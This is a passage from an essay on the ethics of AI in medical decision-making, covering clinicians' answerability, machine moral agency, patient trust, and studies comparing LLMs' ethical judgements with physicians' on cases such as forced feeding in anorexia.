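Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School, both physicians, argued from answerability in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. Their argument concerns what comes next, the choice of tests, treatment and follow-up. It runs roughly like this:

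1. Doctors act under uncertainty and often have good reason to depart from guidelines, because real patients often differ from those in the trials.
2. Somebody must answer to the patient for the risk.
3. Only someone who reasoned about the decision and has a stake in its outcome can really answer for it.
4. An AI system has no stake in the outcome.
5. So a clinician must own the decision, however accurate AI becomes.

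The third premise contains two ideas. The first is that having a stake improves the decision. Parsons and Rodman write that a clinician who will answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose". A clinician who expects to see the patient again also considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things go badly. This is plausible, but having a stake can also make a decision worse. Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica's *Relazione di cura, consenso informato e responsabilità nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an opinion from the committee that advises Italy's government on bioethics, warns that AI may worsen defensive medicine, in which doctors order superfluous tests to protect themselves. An endocrinologist who orders a thyroid biopsy mainly for fear of a lawsuit makes a worse decision because they have something to lose. Whether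 stakes improve decisions overall is an empirical question, and a good enough AI system could make better decisions than clinicians without having a stake.

The other idea is that the doctor is answerable to the patient. In an opinion piece, *When AI Sees, Yet Cannot Judge*, Truscott (2025) writes that AI cannot apologise or testify. A chatbot can produce a fluent apology, but a doctor who apologises also accepts that the patient may complain, that colleagues may review the case, and that she should practise differently afterwards. A more accurate chatbot would be no closer to accepting any of that, so this half of the argument still holds as AI improves.

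One objection is that hospitals and companies have no feelings either, yet courts fine them and patients demand apologies from them. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can fairly be blamed if it faces a choice that matters, can weigh the considerations on each side, and controls what it does, none of which requires feelings. A defender of Parsons and Rodman can reply that institutions answer for their actions through people. Managers explain what happened and may lose their jobs, the owners lose money, and a board can change the practice. If a developer's staff do all this for an AI system, the developer is answering for the system's actions.

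The Italian committee mentions a proposal to make machines directly responsible, backed by compulsory insurance or by guarantee funds that manufacturers pay into. Such a fund could compensate a patient quickly, which is valuable, but the money would still come from manufacturers and the payment would not give the patient an explanation. The comparison with institutions therefore shows that a decider can be answerable without having feelings, but people are still needed somewhere in the arrangement.

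### Can a person answer for a machine's judgement?

Another reply is that AI's inability to answer for a judgement doesn't matter, because a person can answer for it instead. The head of a surgical department already answers for operations she did not perform. Parsons and Rodman partly anticipate this reply. They write that the clinician's ownership "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". A doctor who signs whatever the software recommends gives patients someone to name in a complaint, but contributes little else.

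This condition may be too strict for some uses. In the retinal screening programme described earlier, perhaps nobody looks at the pictures that the algorithm passes as healthy. The health system's managers can still answer for the decision to use it. They can state how many cases it misses, what the alternative was and why they thought the trade-off acceptable, but they can't say why it missed a particular patient's disease. Most people would probably accept the lack of an explanation from a screening test, as they accept that a blood analyser is occasionally wrong, but far fewer would accept it from whoever advised them to have an organ removed.

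Truscott notes that delegating a decision moves its ethical burden upstream, to those who permitted the delegation. Parsons and Rodman have a good case that some person must carry that burden. It takes a further argument to show that this person must also decide each case. (Who deserves blame when nobody reviewed the case is the subject of a later section.)

Doctors disagree about whether generative AI is a tool or a member of the clinical team. Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) describe this dispute in *Tool or Teammate?*, a preprint that grew out of a conference of teams from eight American medical schools. They conclude that accountability rather than capability should govern how AI enters medical training. The dispute may matter less than it seems, because team members are not always accountable for the team's decisions. A medical student belongs to the team but cannot answer for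 a treatment plan, so a supervisor does.

### Acting for reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, a 2015 paper by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, is about weapons but applies to medicine too. One of its arguments, about ability, is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules that someone without moral sense could apply correctly, so a computer that can only follow rules can't judge morally. This argument has become less convincing because nobody programs an LLM with a complete list of moral rules. An LLM learns from a vast number of examples, as people partly do, and whether it has learned well has to be tested.

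In their other argument, Purves and colleagues suppose that the machine always does what a good person would do. They ask the reader to imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war and attacks only legitimate targets, but who enlisted because he wants to kill people. Many would object to sending him, even if his conduct were faultless, because he acts for the wrong reasons. Purves and colleagues think it is also a moral defect that a machine acts for no reasons at all.

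Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, explains why a machine might have no reasons. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a person does but experiences nothing. A moral zombie would give to charity and keep its promises without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz argues that such a creature wouldn't be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it:

1. To judge morally is to respond to reasons, meaning considerations that matter to whoever is judging.
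2. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel pleasure or pain.
3. Algorithms cannot feel.
4. So algorithms do not make moral judgements, even when their output matches one.

A robot that offers to carry someone's shopping, for example, follows an instruction without knowing how it feels to carry a heavy load. Véliz writes that for such a machine, values are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. The thyroid tool fits this description. Its threshold reflects somebody's view that a missed cancer is worse than a needless biopsy, but neither outcome matters to the tool.

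Véliz concedes that she cannot prove the third premise. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms are sentient, and suspects that a machine would need a body like ours to feel anything. More accurate diagnoses wouldn't show that a machine can feel, so almost no improvement in medical skill would refute her argument. It would fail if machines came to feel, but that would be much harder to detect than an improvement in skill.

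Véliz's account of behaviour has dated more. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it one way or another. A doctor can now tell an LLM that a patient dreads surgery and see its recommendation change. Véliz could answer that the new text altered the output without anything coming to matter to the model. That answer is consistent, but it means that no behaviour, however thoughtful it looked, could count against her view, because a zombie by definition behaves as we do.

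Others reject the first premise. Véliz cites the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders, who defend a "mind-less morality" in which artificial systems can be moral agents. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* similarly argues that being responsible means being a fitting target for praise and blame, which requires only sensitivity to them and behaviour that meets society's expectations, whatever goes on inside. But the article describes this sensitivity as feeling the sting of disapproval and the pleasure of approval. That requires sentience, unless "feeling" only means adjusting after criticism, a standard that a spam filter might meet to a small degree.

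### Do the decider's reasons matter to the patient?

Even if Véliz is right, it doesn't follow that doctors should ignore an AI system's recommendations. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) relies on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which show that the act is right. A surgeon's motivating reason for operating may be that she wants to be famous, but the operation is still justified if it gives the patient the best chance of recovery.

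Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeals court. Appeal judges check whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound, without trying to discover what really moved her, which she may not know herself. They argue that the human mind is also "much like a black box", and that people have long trusted paracetamol without fully understanding how it works. The Italian committee similarly accepts that complex decisions, human or artificial, don't always break down into transparent steps, and asks for adequate, clinically meaningful reasons instead of a complete explanation.

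On this view, when an algorithm allocates donor organs, people should ask whether the resulting pattern of allocation is defensible. Seeing how the algorithm works isn't enough. Babic and colleagues imagine a perfectly transparent algorithm that lowers a patient's chances of getting an organ if the patient drives a red sports car. People who understood how it worked would rightly trust it less.

This reply shows that even if AI has no reasons of its own, it doesn't follow that nobody should act on its advice. People still have to decide which normative reasons count, so the AI isn't making the ethical judgement. Babic and colleagues leave open how to balance competing moral theories and whether anyone should ever automate justification.

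Motives also matter for a practical reason that is missing from the reply. People value good motives partly because they predict what someone will do when nobody is checking or when the rules don't fit. The surgeon who wants fame may turn away high-risk patients who would worsen her results. The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need also met its target in a way that disadvantaged some patients. Broader testing can catch such faults, so this practical worry should shrink as AI improves, even if the philosophical one remains.

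People who care mostly about outcomes take the objection further. A Viewpoint article in *JAMA* in August 2026 argued that for cognitive tasks, AI alone is "likely to be better than physician-only or physician-AI hybrid care", according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. The article's claim is a forecast, and its co-authors include the chief executive of an AI health company and the founder of a venture capital firm. Suppose the forecast comes true, and doctors choose the wrong treatment for 10 patients in every 100 while AI does so for 6. Anyone who insists that the decision-maker must act for the right reasons then has to explain why this is worth four more badly treated patients in every 100. Purves's example of the soldier doesn't help much here, because he kills nobody whom a soldier with better motives would have spared.

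### The individual patient

In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, Parsons describes two 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomas, with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Both can have surgery or radiation now, with a risk of incontinence and changes to sexual function, or have regular tests and treat the cancer only if it grows. Parsons cites a 15-year study in which fewer than 3 in 100 men died of the disease whichever option they chose, although the cancer spread about twice as often in men who chose monitoring.

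Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to live with an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. Tomas has advanced heart failure, which is likely to harm him sooner than the tumour will, and he has seen a friend come out of radiation in worse shape. His doctor recommends monitoring, and he is relieved. The two men have the same biopsy result and statistics but make opposite decisions, and both decisions seem right.

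Many argue from cases like this that no statistic can settle a treatment decision, because statistics describe groups and the decision concerns one person. The Italian committee comes close to saying so. It holds that AI supplies data, not decisions, and that a doctor must consider the results in the context of the patient's clinical and personal history. *IA in sanità, il medico non perda la capacità di giudizio* (2026), a bioethicist's commentary on the committee's opinion, published in the Italian Catholic newspaper Avvenire, draws a sharper contrast with averages, arguing that what holds for a thousand similar patients may not hold for the one being treated.

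That is also true of doctors, whose experience comes from other patients, usually far fewer than a database holds. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl found that simple formulas usually predicted at least as well as clinicians did. He also gave the best-known example of a formula's limits. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, the observer should overrule it. Tomas's heart failure is a similar reason to overrule a formula, but it is in his medical record, where an AI system could find it.

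Some facts about a patient are harder to record. Truscott gives tone, posture and silence as examples, and doubts that sensors can capture what such signs mean in a particular person. He may be right about current systems, but this is still a claim about how well AI judges, and better data would weaken it. The comparison also somewhat overstates how well doctors know their patients. Tomas's doctor had looked after him for years, but many patients get a few minutes with a doctor they have never met, who knows no more about their fears than a chatbot would before being told.

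A further problem is that software can impose its designers' values on patients, which *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) calls "machine paternalism". Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, not by the quality of that life. Tomas might have got the wrong advice from a system like that. One remedy is to build software that takes the patient's values as an input. A simpler one is for doctors to know what the software is designed to achieve and tell the patient.

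Maurizio Mori, a philosopher on the Italian committee, voted for its opinion but attached a dissenting note. He complains that his colleagues treat AI as a more refined screwdriver, and answers their warning that it is fallible by pointing out that people are too. He thinks AI can help to establish what patients want, and points to a project called P4, which would train a language model on a person's own writings and records to predict which treatment they would choose when they can no longer say. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler's review of studies, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), found that relatives and other stand-ins predicted the patient's choice correctly only 68% of the time.

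Even a flawless prediction wouldn't make it right to skip asking Marcus, who can speak for himself and may change his mind. This part of the argument doesn't depend on how good AI is, but it reserves the decision for the patient and gives the doctor no special claim to it. Mori criticises the committee on similar grounds, because it lists protecting doctors' professional autonomy among its priorities. In his view, the patient's consent comes first and the doctor's role follows from it.

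Avvenire's commentary has a reply that would apply to any machine. It appeals to *prudentia*, the classical virtue of applying general knowledge to a single case and accepting the risk of doing so. The commentator holds that no algorithm can have this virtue, because exercising it means one person answering for another. This argument no longer rests on the difference between averages and individuals, and has become the same as Parsons and Rodman's.

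### Trust and reliance

In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), Joshua Hatherley argues that patients can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. People are disappointed when a shelf they rely on collapses, but they feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, because they had counted on the friend's goodwill. An AI system has no goodwill to count on, so it can only be reliable or unreliable. Hatherley also argues that good care depends on trust between patient and doctor. He thinks this relationship will suffer if doctors defer to AI as the authority on diagnosis and treatment, because patients will increasingly depend on something they cannot trust.

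The distinction seems sound, and greater accuracy wouldn't remove it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* accepts a version of it and treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. It is less clear how much patients lose. They already rely on scanners, laboratories and drug factories they have no relationship with, and they still trust their doctors. Trust can also harm patients, who may trust a kind but incompetent doctor for years. A patient choosing between a system that is right more often and a person who can betray them might sensibly choose the system.

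In the Gallup poll described earlier, few American adults were comfortable with AI reviewing their medical images without a doctor involved. That supports Hatherley's premise, at least for patients today. But attitudes can change as people become familiar with AI, and the fact that people prefer to have a doctor involved doesn't show that the doctor improves the decision.

Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, lists five duties of a clinician: trust, compassion, communication, respect for autonomy and recognition of the patient as a person. Hirmiz opposes keeping AI out of medicine, but also opposes replacing clinicians with it, partly because AI has a limited capacity for each of these duties. Progress in AI would not affect all five in the same way. Communication is largely a skill, and AI can get better at it, but compassion, if it means feeling something for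 the patient, again raises Véliz's question about sentience.

Even if patients need compassion from a person, that person need not make the decisions. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, Prasad guesses that long conversations about the end of life take up about 5% of an oncologist's week, and points out that a nurse or a palliative care doctor could hold many of them. He imagines AI making the medical decisions while a local nurse with a good bedside manner visits the patient at home, which some patients might prefer to waiting in a distant clinic. This arrangement answers the argument from compassion better than the one from answerability, because the nurse could comfort the patient but could not explain or defend a decision she had no part in.

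It also assumes that hospitals would pay for the visits. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, doubt the similar promise that AI will give doctors more time with each patient. Managers can count patients more easily than they can measure care, so they may use the time saved to schedule more patients.

### AI as a moral adviser

Some writers argue instead that machines could improve moral judgement. The computer scientist James Gips suggested in 1994 that few people live as moral saints, "but a robot could", and the philosopher Eric Dietrich has even proposed that humans leave the planet to better-behaved machines. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, which is sceptical of such claims, traces them to the assumption that a robot would be impartial, unemotional, consistent and tireless. But consistency is only a virtue if the judgement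 is good, and the algorithm that predicted cost was perfectly consistent.

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu make a more modest proposal in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018). They start from Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. No human meets this standard, but they think software could come closer. Unlike Firth's observer, their adviser would work from the user's own principles. It would gather the facts, apply those principles without fatigue or favouritism, and recommend a choice, which the user could accept or reject.

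An intensive care consultant might have one free bed and two patients who need it. She has told an AI adviser that she gives weight to urgency and the chance of survival, and none to social position. She leans towards the patient whose relatives are on the ward arguing for him, but the adviser's output shows that her own principles favour the other patient. She may realise that the relatives had swayed her, or that her principles left something out, such as a promise she made to the patient she first favoured. Either way, she has probably judged better than she would have alone.

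None of the arguments about answerability, sentience or trust rules out this kind of adviser, because the consultant still decides. Véliz could regard it as an elaborate list of values and use it anyway. There are two harder objections. An adviser that works from its user's principles will also work from bad ones, and may make a prejudice look better reasoned than it is. It is also unclear who the user should be in a clinic. The principles should mostly be Marcus's when the decision is about his prostate, but the consultant's principles alone shouldn't determine who gets the last intensive care bed, since both patients have a claim to a rule that the hospital can defend in public.

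The adviser also tests Parsons and Rodman's condition that the clinician must still reason. A consultant who questions the adviser's output meets this condition. If she habitually accepts the output, she will have trouble explaining to the family the next day why their father didn't get the bed. She could read them the adviser's reasons, which might be excellent, but she could not honestly say that she had weighed them.

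## How well do AI systems handle ethical questions in medicine?

The Human Values Project, an international research project led from Harvard Medical School, studies which values AI systems act on when they give medical advice. Isaac Kohane, who chairs the school's department of biomedical informatics, founded it. In *The Human Values Project* (2025), Kohane called for the project because medicine already uses AI models for triage, which means sorting patients by who needs care first. He wanted to record what professionals and lay people decide in many kinds of cases, and what they think people ought to decide. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* mentions plans to test models in settings such as rural India and cities in China and the United States.

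Kohane describes one of the project's cases in the Harvard Gazette interview *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans*. A woman with severe anorexia is vomiting, and her electrolytes, the salts that keep the heart and muscles working, are out of balance. Her heart rate and ECG look normal. She refuses to eat but says she will tomorrow. When the project asked doctors around the world whether to put in a feeding tube against her will, they split about evenly, and so did the AI models.

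Medical ethicists often analyse such conflicts with four principles, which *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* traces to Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Autonomy means respecting the decisions of patients who are able to make them. Beneficence means acting in the patient's best interest, and nonmaleficence means avoiding foreseeable harm. Justice means sharing benefits, risks and resources fairly. In the anorexia case, beneficence supports using the tube. Autonomy supports waiting, unless starvation has impaired the woman's ability to decide, and doctors may also disagree about whether it has. Nonmaleficence could support either choice, since starvation could kill her but force-feeding can injure and frighten her. Autonomy often takes precedence in practice, but the framework doesn't rank the four principles.

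Kohane says American doctors gave autonomy much more weight than doctors in East Asia, South America and Central Europe did, and suggests medical education or fear of lawsuits as the reason. The models gave autonomy less weight than American doctors did, and their answers were on average closer to those of doctors elsewhere. Each model's answers also leaned consistently in one direction, some towards autonomy and others towards beneficence or justice. Kohane gives no sample sizes in the interview, so the regional comparison is hard to assess.

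### Working out priorities from choices

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin, Kohane and colleagues (2026) gave 50 ethical dilemmas to 12 LLMs and 25 US physicians. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient go. An LLM drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed. Each physician answered every case once, and each model answered every case ten times.

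The researchers then worked backwards from choices to priorities. They scored each option on each principle: +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's score from the first's gives a difference Δ for each principle. They assumed that these differences predict the share of answers, p, that favour the first option:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

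The four weights w stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. A model that consistently chooses what the patient wants, even when the patient would benefit less, gets a high weight for autonomy. The researchers convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models rarely changed their answers, and 11 of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. Their written explanations usually mentioned the values on both sides before giving the same answer again. Eight models' priorities were about as close to the physicians' combined profile as individual physicians' priorities were. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a share of only 6 to 13%, compared with about 44% for the physicians.

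These percentages are less precise than they look. When eight physicians scored the options again, pairs of them agreed on an average of only 59% of the scores, and the top principle stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models under the new scores. The set of models closest to the physicians changed much less. The evidence that GPT-5.2 differs from this panel is therefore stronger than the evidence for which principle it puts first. The panellists were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres. The test also forces a choice between two options, whereas a doctor might persuade the woman with anorexia to accept a nutritional drink and then reassess her in the evening.

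Other studies find that models agree with each other fairly often. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (2024), three LLMs wrote 1,248 ethics questions and answered them all, while 12 physicians each answered a tenth. Pairs of LLMs agreed on 76.8% of answers. Physicians agreed with an LLM on 57.9%, about as often as they agreed with each other (55.9%).

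*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 yes-or-no questions about whether to go ahead with a proposed action. Pairs of models agreed 79% of the time. Four of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered yes to between 39% and 44% of the proposals, while Llama-3-8B, a small, older model, answered yes to 17%. The typical scenario was only 18 words long, so it left out most of what a doctor would want to know. The researchers set no correct answers, so a model's rate of yes answers doesn't show whether it was right.

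### Do models notice what is different about a case?

A model that always gives the same answer may be applying a principle, or it may be repeating an answer it learned for a similar-looking case. Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, tested for this by altering well-known puzzles. In one, a boy is hurt in a car crash that kills his father, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The researchers changed the text to make clear that the surgeon was the father, but some models still answered that it was the mother. In another puzzle, parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. In the altered version the parents had agreed, but models still recommended overriding a refusal.

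MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) reports that models sometimes missed the change and usually went back to the well-known answer. Unlike the anorexia case, these puzzles have a right answer, because the text states whether the parents agreed. A doctor who made the same mistake would be arguing with parents who had already agreed. The models included ChatGPT-o1, which its developer had built to reason step by step. Mount Sinai, the New York medical school where some of the researchers work, compares these mistakes to the fast, intuitive human thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

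Newer models sometimes change their decisions when the details of a case change. Chandak and colleagues tested three recent models on rewritten versions of their cases. Rewording a case without changing its meaning altered fewer than 9% of decisions, while reversing the ethically important details altered 23%. Most decisions therefore stayed the same even after the reversal, though some of them may have been right in both versions.

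In a clinic, the patient's wishes may matter more than any other detail. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models two cases based on American patients' records, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. He added patient statements such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life" and asked each model to rate how aggressive its recommended treatment was on a scale from 1 to 5. Without these statements, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. Every response included a statement that the patient's values had been taken into account, but adding those values moved the scores by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. DeepSeek-R1's scores moved in the expected direction in every comparison, and Gemini's did in 62.5%.

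This is a pilot study, with only two cases and scores that the models gave themselves. A small shift can also be correct, because a patient with chest pain may need the same tests whatever he thinks about long-term treatment. But a doctor can't treat a model's claim that its advice accounts for the patient's wishes as evidence that it does. One way to check is to give the model the opposite preference and see whether the advice changes.

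Models can also respond to details that have little to do with the patient. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that LLMs tended to favour equal distribution of resources over patient benefit. They chose options that served autonomy or beneficence more often when the case named an individual or a medical team as the decision-maker than when it named a committee. This is partly sensible, since a committee often has to share out a budget, but it also means that a hospital could unintentionally shift a model's leanings by how it words a case. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* likewise found that models' judgements depended on the dilemma and did not follow a single utilitarian pattern of always favouring the greatest total benefit.

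### How people rate AI's moral advice

Another approach is to ask people whose moral advice is better. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the AI's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, though not significantly more nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such findings cautiously because the column's questions are so difficult.

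Style may explain part of the result. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about an earlier experiment in which people compared ChatGPT-4's moral explanations with those of undergraduates. A pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* tried to remove the difference in style by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. Who does the rating also matters. Terwiesch and Meincke's *The AI Ethicist* (2023), also based on Appiah's column, found that people recruited online chose GPT-4's advice 60% of the time, while business students and a panel of academics and clergy had no significant preference.

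The ratings show that many readers find AI's moral advice at least as convincing as an expert's. But convincing advice can still be wrong, and a patient's family will usually have no expert's answer to compare it with. The column's dilemmas are also mostly about everyday life. The ratings don't show whether GPT-4o would have advised the anorexia patient's family well.

### Spotting bias in Rwanda

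People have to notice an ethical problem before they can weigh it. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs can check other models' medical advice, a job that developers increasingly want to automate. Local clinicians and five LLMs answered questions from Rwandan community health workers. Six other clinicians and five LLM judges then scored about 3,000 of these answers on 11 criteria, including accuracy, possible harm and potential for demographic bias, such as by age, sex, ethnicity or income.

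The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, gave scores equivalent to the clinicians' on 4 of the 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was generally too lenient and GPT-5 too harsh. Combining several judges raised that number only to 5. Every judge gave nearly every answer a perfect score on demographic bias, but the clinicians saw potential for bias in some answers.

Williams and colleagues point out that a model may disagree with clinicians because the model is right. That could explain some of the mismatches, especially since the clinicians had a bias of their own: they favoured human-written answers much more than the LLM judges did. This explanation is less plausible for demographic bias, because the local clinicians would have had to be wrong almost every time they saw a problem. The judges had short instructions and only four worked examples, so more detailed instructions about Rwanda might have helped.

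Cost is the main argument for LLM judges. A clinician's evaluation cost about $9 per answer, compared with about 12 cents for the most expensive model. A clinic that can't afford clinicians' evaluations might otherwise have no checks. It could use a model to catch answers that omit important information and save its clinicians' time for problems such as bias, which the models missed.

### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

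Some ethical questions depend on the wishes of a patient who can't express them. If a woman in a coma left no instructions about staying on a ventilator, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have chosen. Relatives are right about 68% of the time, according to the review by Shalowitz and colleagues mentioned earlier.

A patient preference predictor is a tool that makes this guess from data. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed one in 2014 that would survey thousands of people about which treatments they would want in various conditions, and record characteristics such as their age, sex and religion. A statistical model would then find which characteristics go with which choices and estimate what an incapacitated patient with the same characteristics would want. The LLM-based P4 project, which Brian Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024, would use the patient's own writings and past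 decisions instead of a survey. They argue that this is feasible but don't report how accurate it would be.

Smucker and colleagues (2000) found that simply assuming an elderly patient wants what most patients want was about as accurate as asking the person the patient had chosen to decide. But overall accuracy can hide which patients the mistakes affect. Suppose 80 of 100 patients in a certain condition would refuse a ventilator and 20 would want one. A tool that always predicts refusal is right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for relatives, but if doctors followed it, all 20 patients who wanted a ventilator would die against their wishes. A daughter may know that her mother is one of those 20, even if she is less accurate than the tool on average.

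Researchers also have to test these tools on people who can still say what they want, usually by asking them to imagine an illness. But people who later get the illness sometimes change their minds. If the predictor is based on an LLM, the model's own leaning might also influence its prediction of what the patient wants. GPT-5.2, for example, tended to recommend aggressive treatment in Basu's two cases.

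A more fundamental objection is that even a correct prediction isn't the patient's own choice. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) compares survey-based predictors to "naked statistical evidence" in court. If most people at a concert sneaked in without paying, that isn't enough to convict any particular person who attended. Similarly, the fact that most 70-year-old Catholic women would refuse a ventilator seems a poor reason to withdraw one from a particular woman in that group. P4 partly avoids the problem because it would rely on what the patient herself wrote and decided.

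A relative's guess isn't the patient's choice either, so the objection alone doesn't justify letting relatives decide. But relatives may have a different claim, which is that some patients want them to decide. Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked seriously ill and elderly American patients whether they would want doctors to follow their stated wishes about resuscitation or let their family and physician decide. More than 70% preferred to leave the decision to their family and physician. Even a perfectly accurate tool could override these patients' wish to have someone they trusted make the decision.

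The simplest remedy is to ask people in advance whether they want a predictor used and how much weight it should have relative to their family's view. Using it would then carry out their own choice. If someone was never asked, a prediction could still help relatives who have no idea what to say, as long as doctors present it as one piece of evidence.

### What can a test establish when experts disagree?

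MedEthEx, an early attempt to automate medical ethics, learned from one ethicist's judgements of a series of cases. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that it couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it would approximate its trainer's advice. A test that marks answers against one expert's opinion has the same limit.

Testing a model against a panel of doctors broadens the comparison but doesn't measure whether the model's answers are ethically right. In 1961, Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar 1979 survey by Dennis Novack and colleagues, 97% preferred to tell them. A model tested against the doctors in the 1961 survey would have scored well for withholding the diagnosis.

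Tests are more conclusive about failures that nobody defends, such as claiming that parents refused treatment when they agreed to it, or changing advice because someone reworded a sentence. Tests can also describe a model's leanings without grading them. This can warn a hospital that a model gives autonomy much less weight than the hospital's doctors do. Doctors split evenly on the anorexia case, so neither answer can count as an error. A model that performed well on every such test might be a competent adviser, but competence alone wouldn't make it answerable for the decision.

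### When a hospital buys one model

The leaning of her hospital's model matters more to a patient than the leanings of other models. Suppose a hospital treats 40 patients a year like the woman with anorexia. If its doctors are evenly split and decide separately, about 20 patients will get a feeding tube against their will. If the doctors all follow one consistent model, either all 40 or none will get one.

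The second arrangement has some advantages. It is hard to justify force-feeding one patient and not another just because different doctors were on duty, and a hospital with a single policy can publish it, defend it and change it. But patients can now ask for another doctor or a second opinion, as Chandak and colleagues note, and asking the same model again is unlikely to produce a different recommendation. A poor recommendation would also affect every patient in the same position, not just one doctor's patients.

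The models in their study differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, so whoever signs the contract is choosing between models that handle ethical questions differently. That person may be comparing prices and security features without knowing that the decision also affects how much weight patients' refusals are given. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a proposal, led by Kohane, to label clinical AI tools with the values they favour, such as saving costs or aggressive treatment. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* explains that developers would test each tool on a large library of cases in which values conflict, to show how the tool behaves rather than to find one correct answer.

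A label would have to be fairly detailed. GPT-5.2's recommendations were one point more aggressive in Basu's heart case than in his cancer case, so a single score would have misdescribed the model in both cases. The label would also need updating with each new version of the model.

Hospitals could instead consult several models with different leanings and show doctors where they disagree. This would restore some of the variety that a single model removes, but it costs more, and someone has to decide which models to include and what to do when they split evenly. Kohane also thinks that developers can and should adjust models to local values. That would suit American patients who want more say than the average model gives them. But where doctors routinely override their patients, a model adjusted to match the doctors would recommend overriding them too.

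## Who is morally responsible when an AI-assisted decision harms a patient?

Blame usually requires control and knowledge, and when an AI system is used, everyone involved may have too little of one or the other. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that reads the coded data in a diabetic patient's record and recommends starting insulin. The doctor can accept the recommendation or make her own decision, but she may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. One of those patients could start insulin she doesn't need, and her blood sugar could drop so low that she falls and breaks a hip.

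The doctor had control, because she could have refused the recommendation, but she didn't know the one fact that would have given her a reason to. The developer's engineers could have found out how accurate the system was for each group, but they never met the patient and had no say in what the doctor did. They also couldn't have explained this particular recommendation, because the system had derived the rule behind it from a large number of records. The hospital's managers controlled the purchase and could have tried the system on their own patients first, but a trial with only 30 patients from the affected group might not have revealed the weakness.

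Some of these excuses are better than others. An engineer who could have known about the problem but never compared results between ethnic groups is guilty of ordinary carelessness. Responsibility is harder to judge when everybody did what anyone could reasonably ask of them and the patient still broke her hip.

### Where the idea of a responsibility gap comes from

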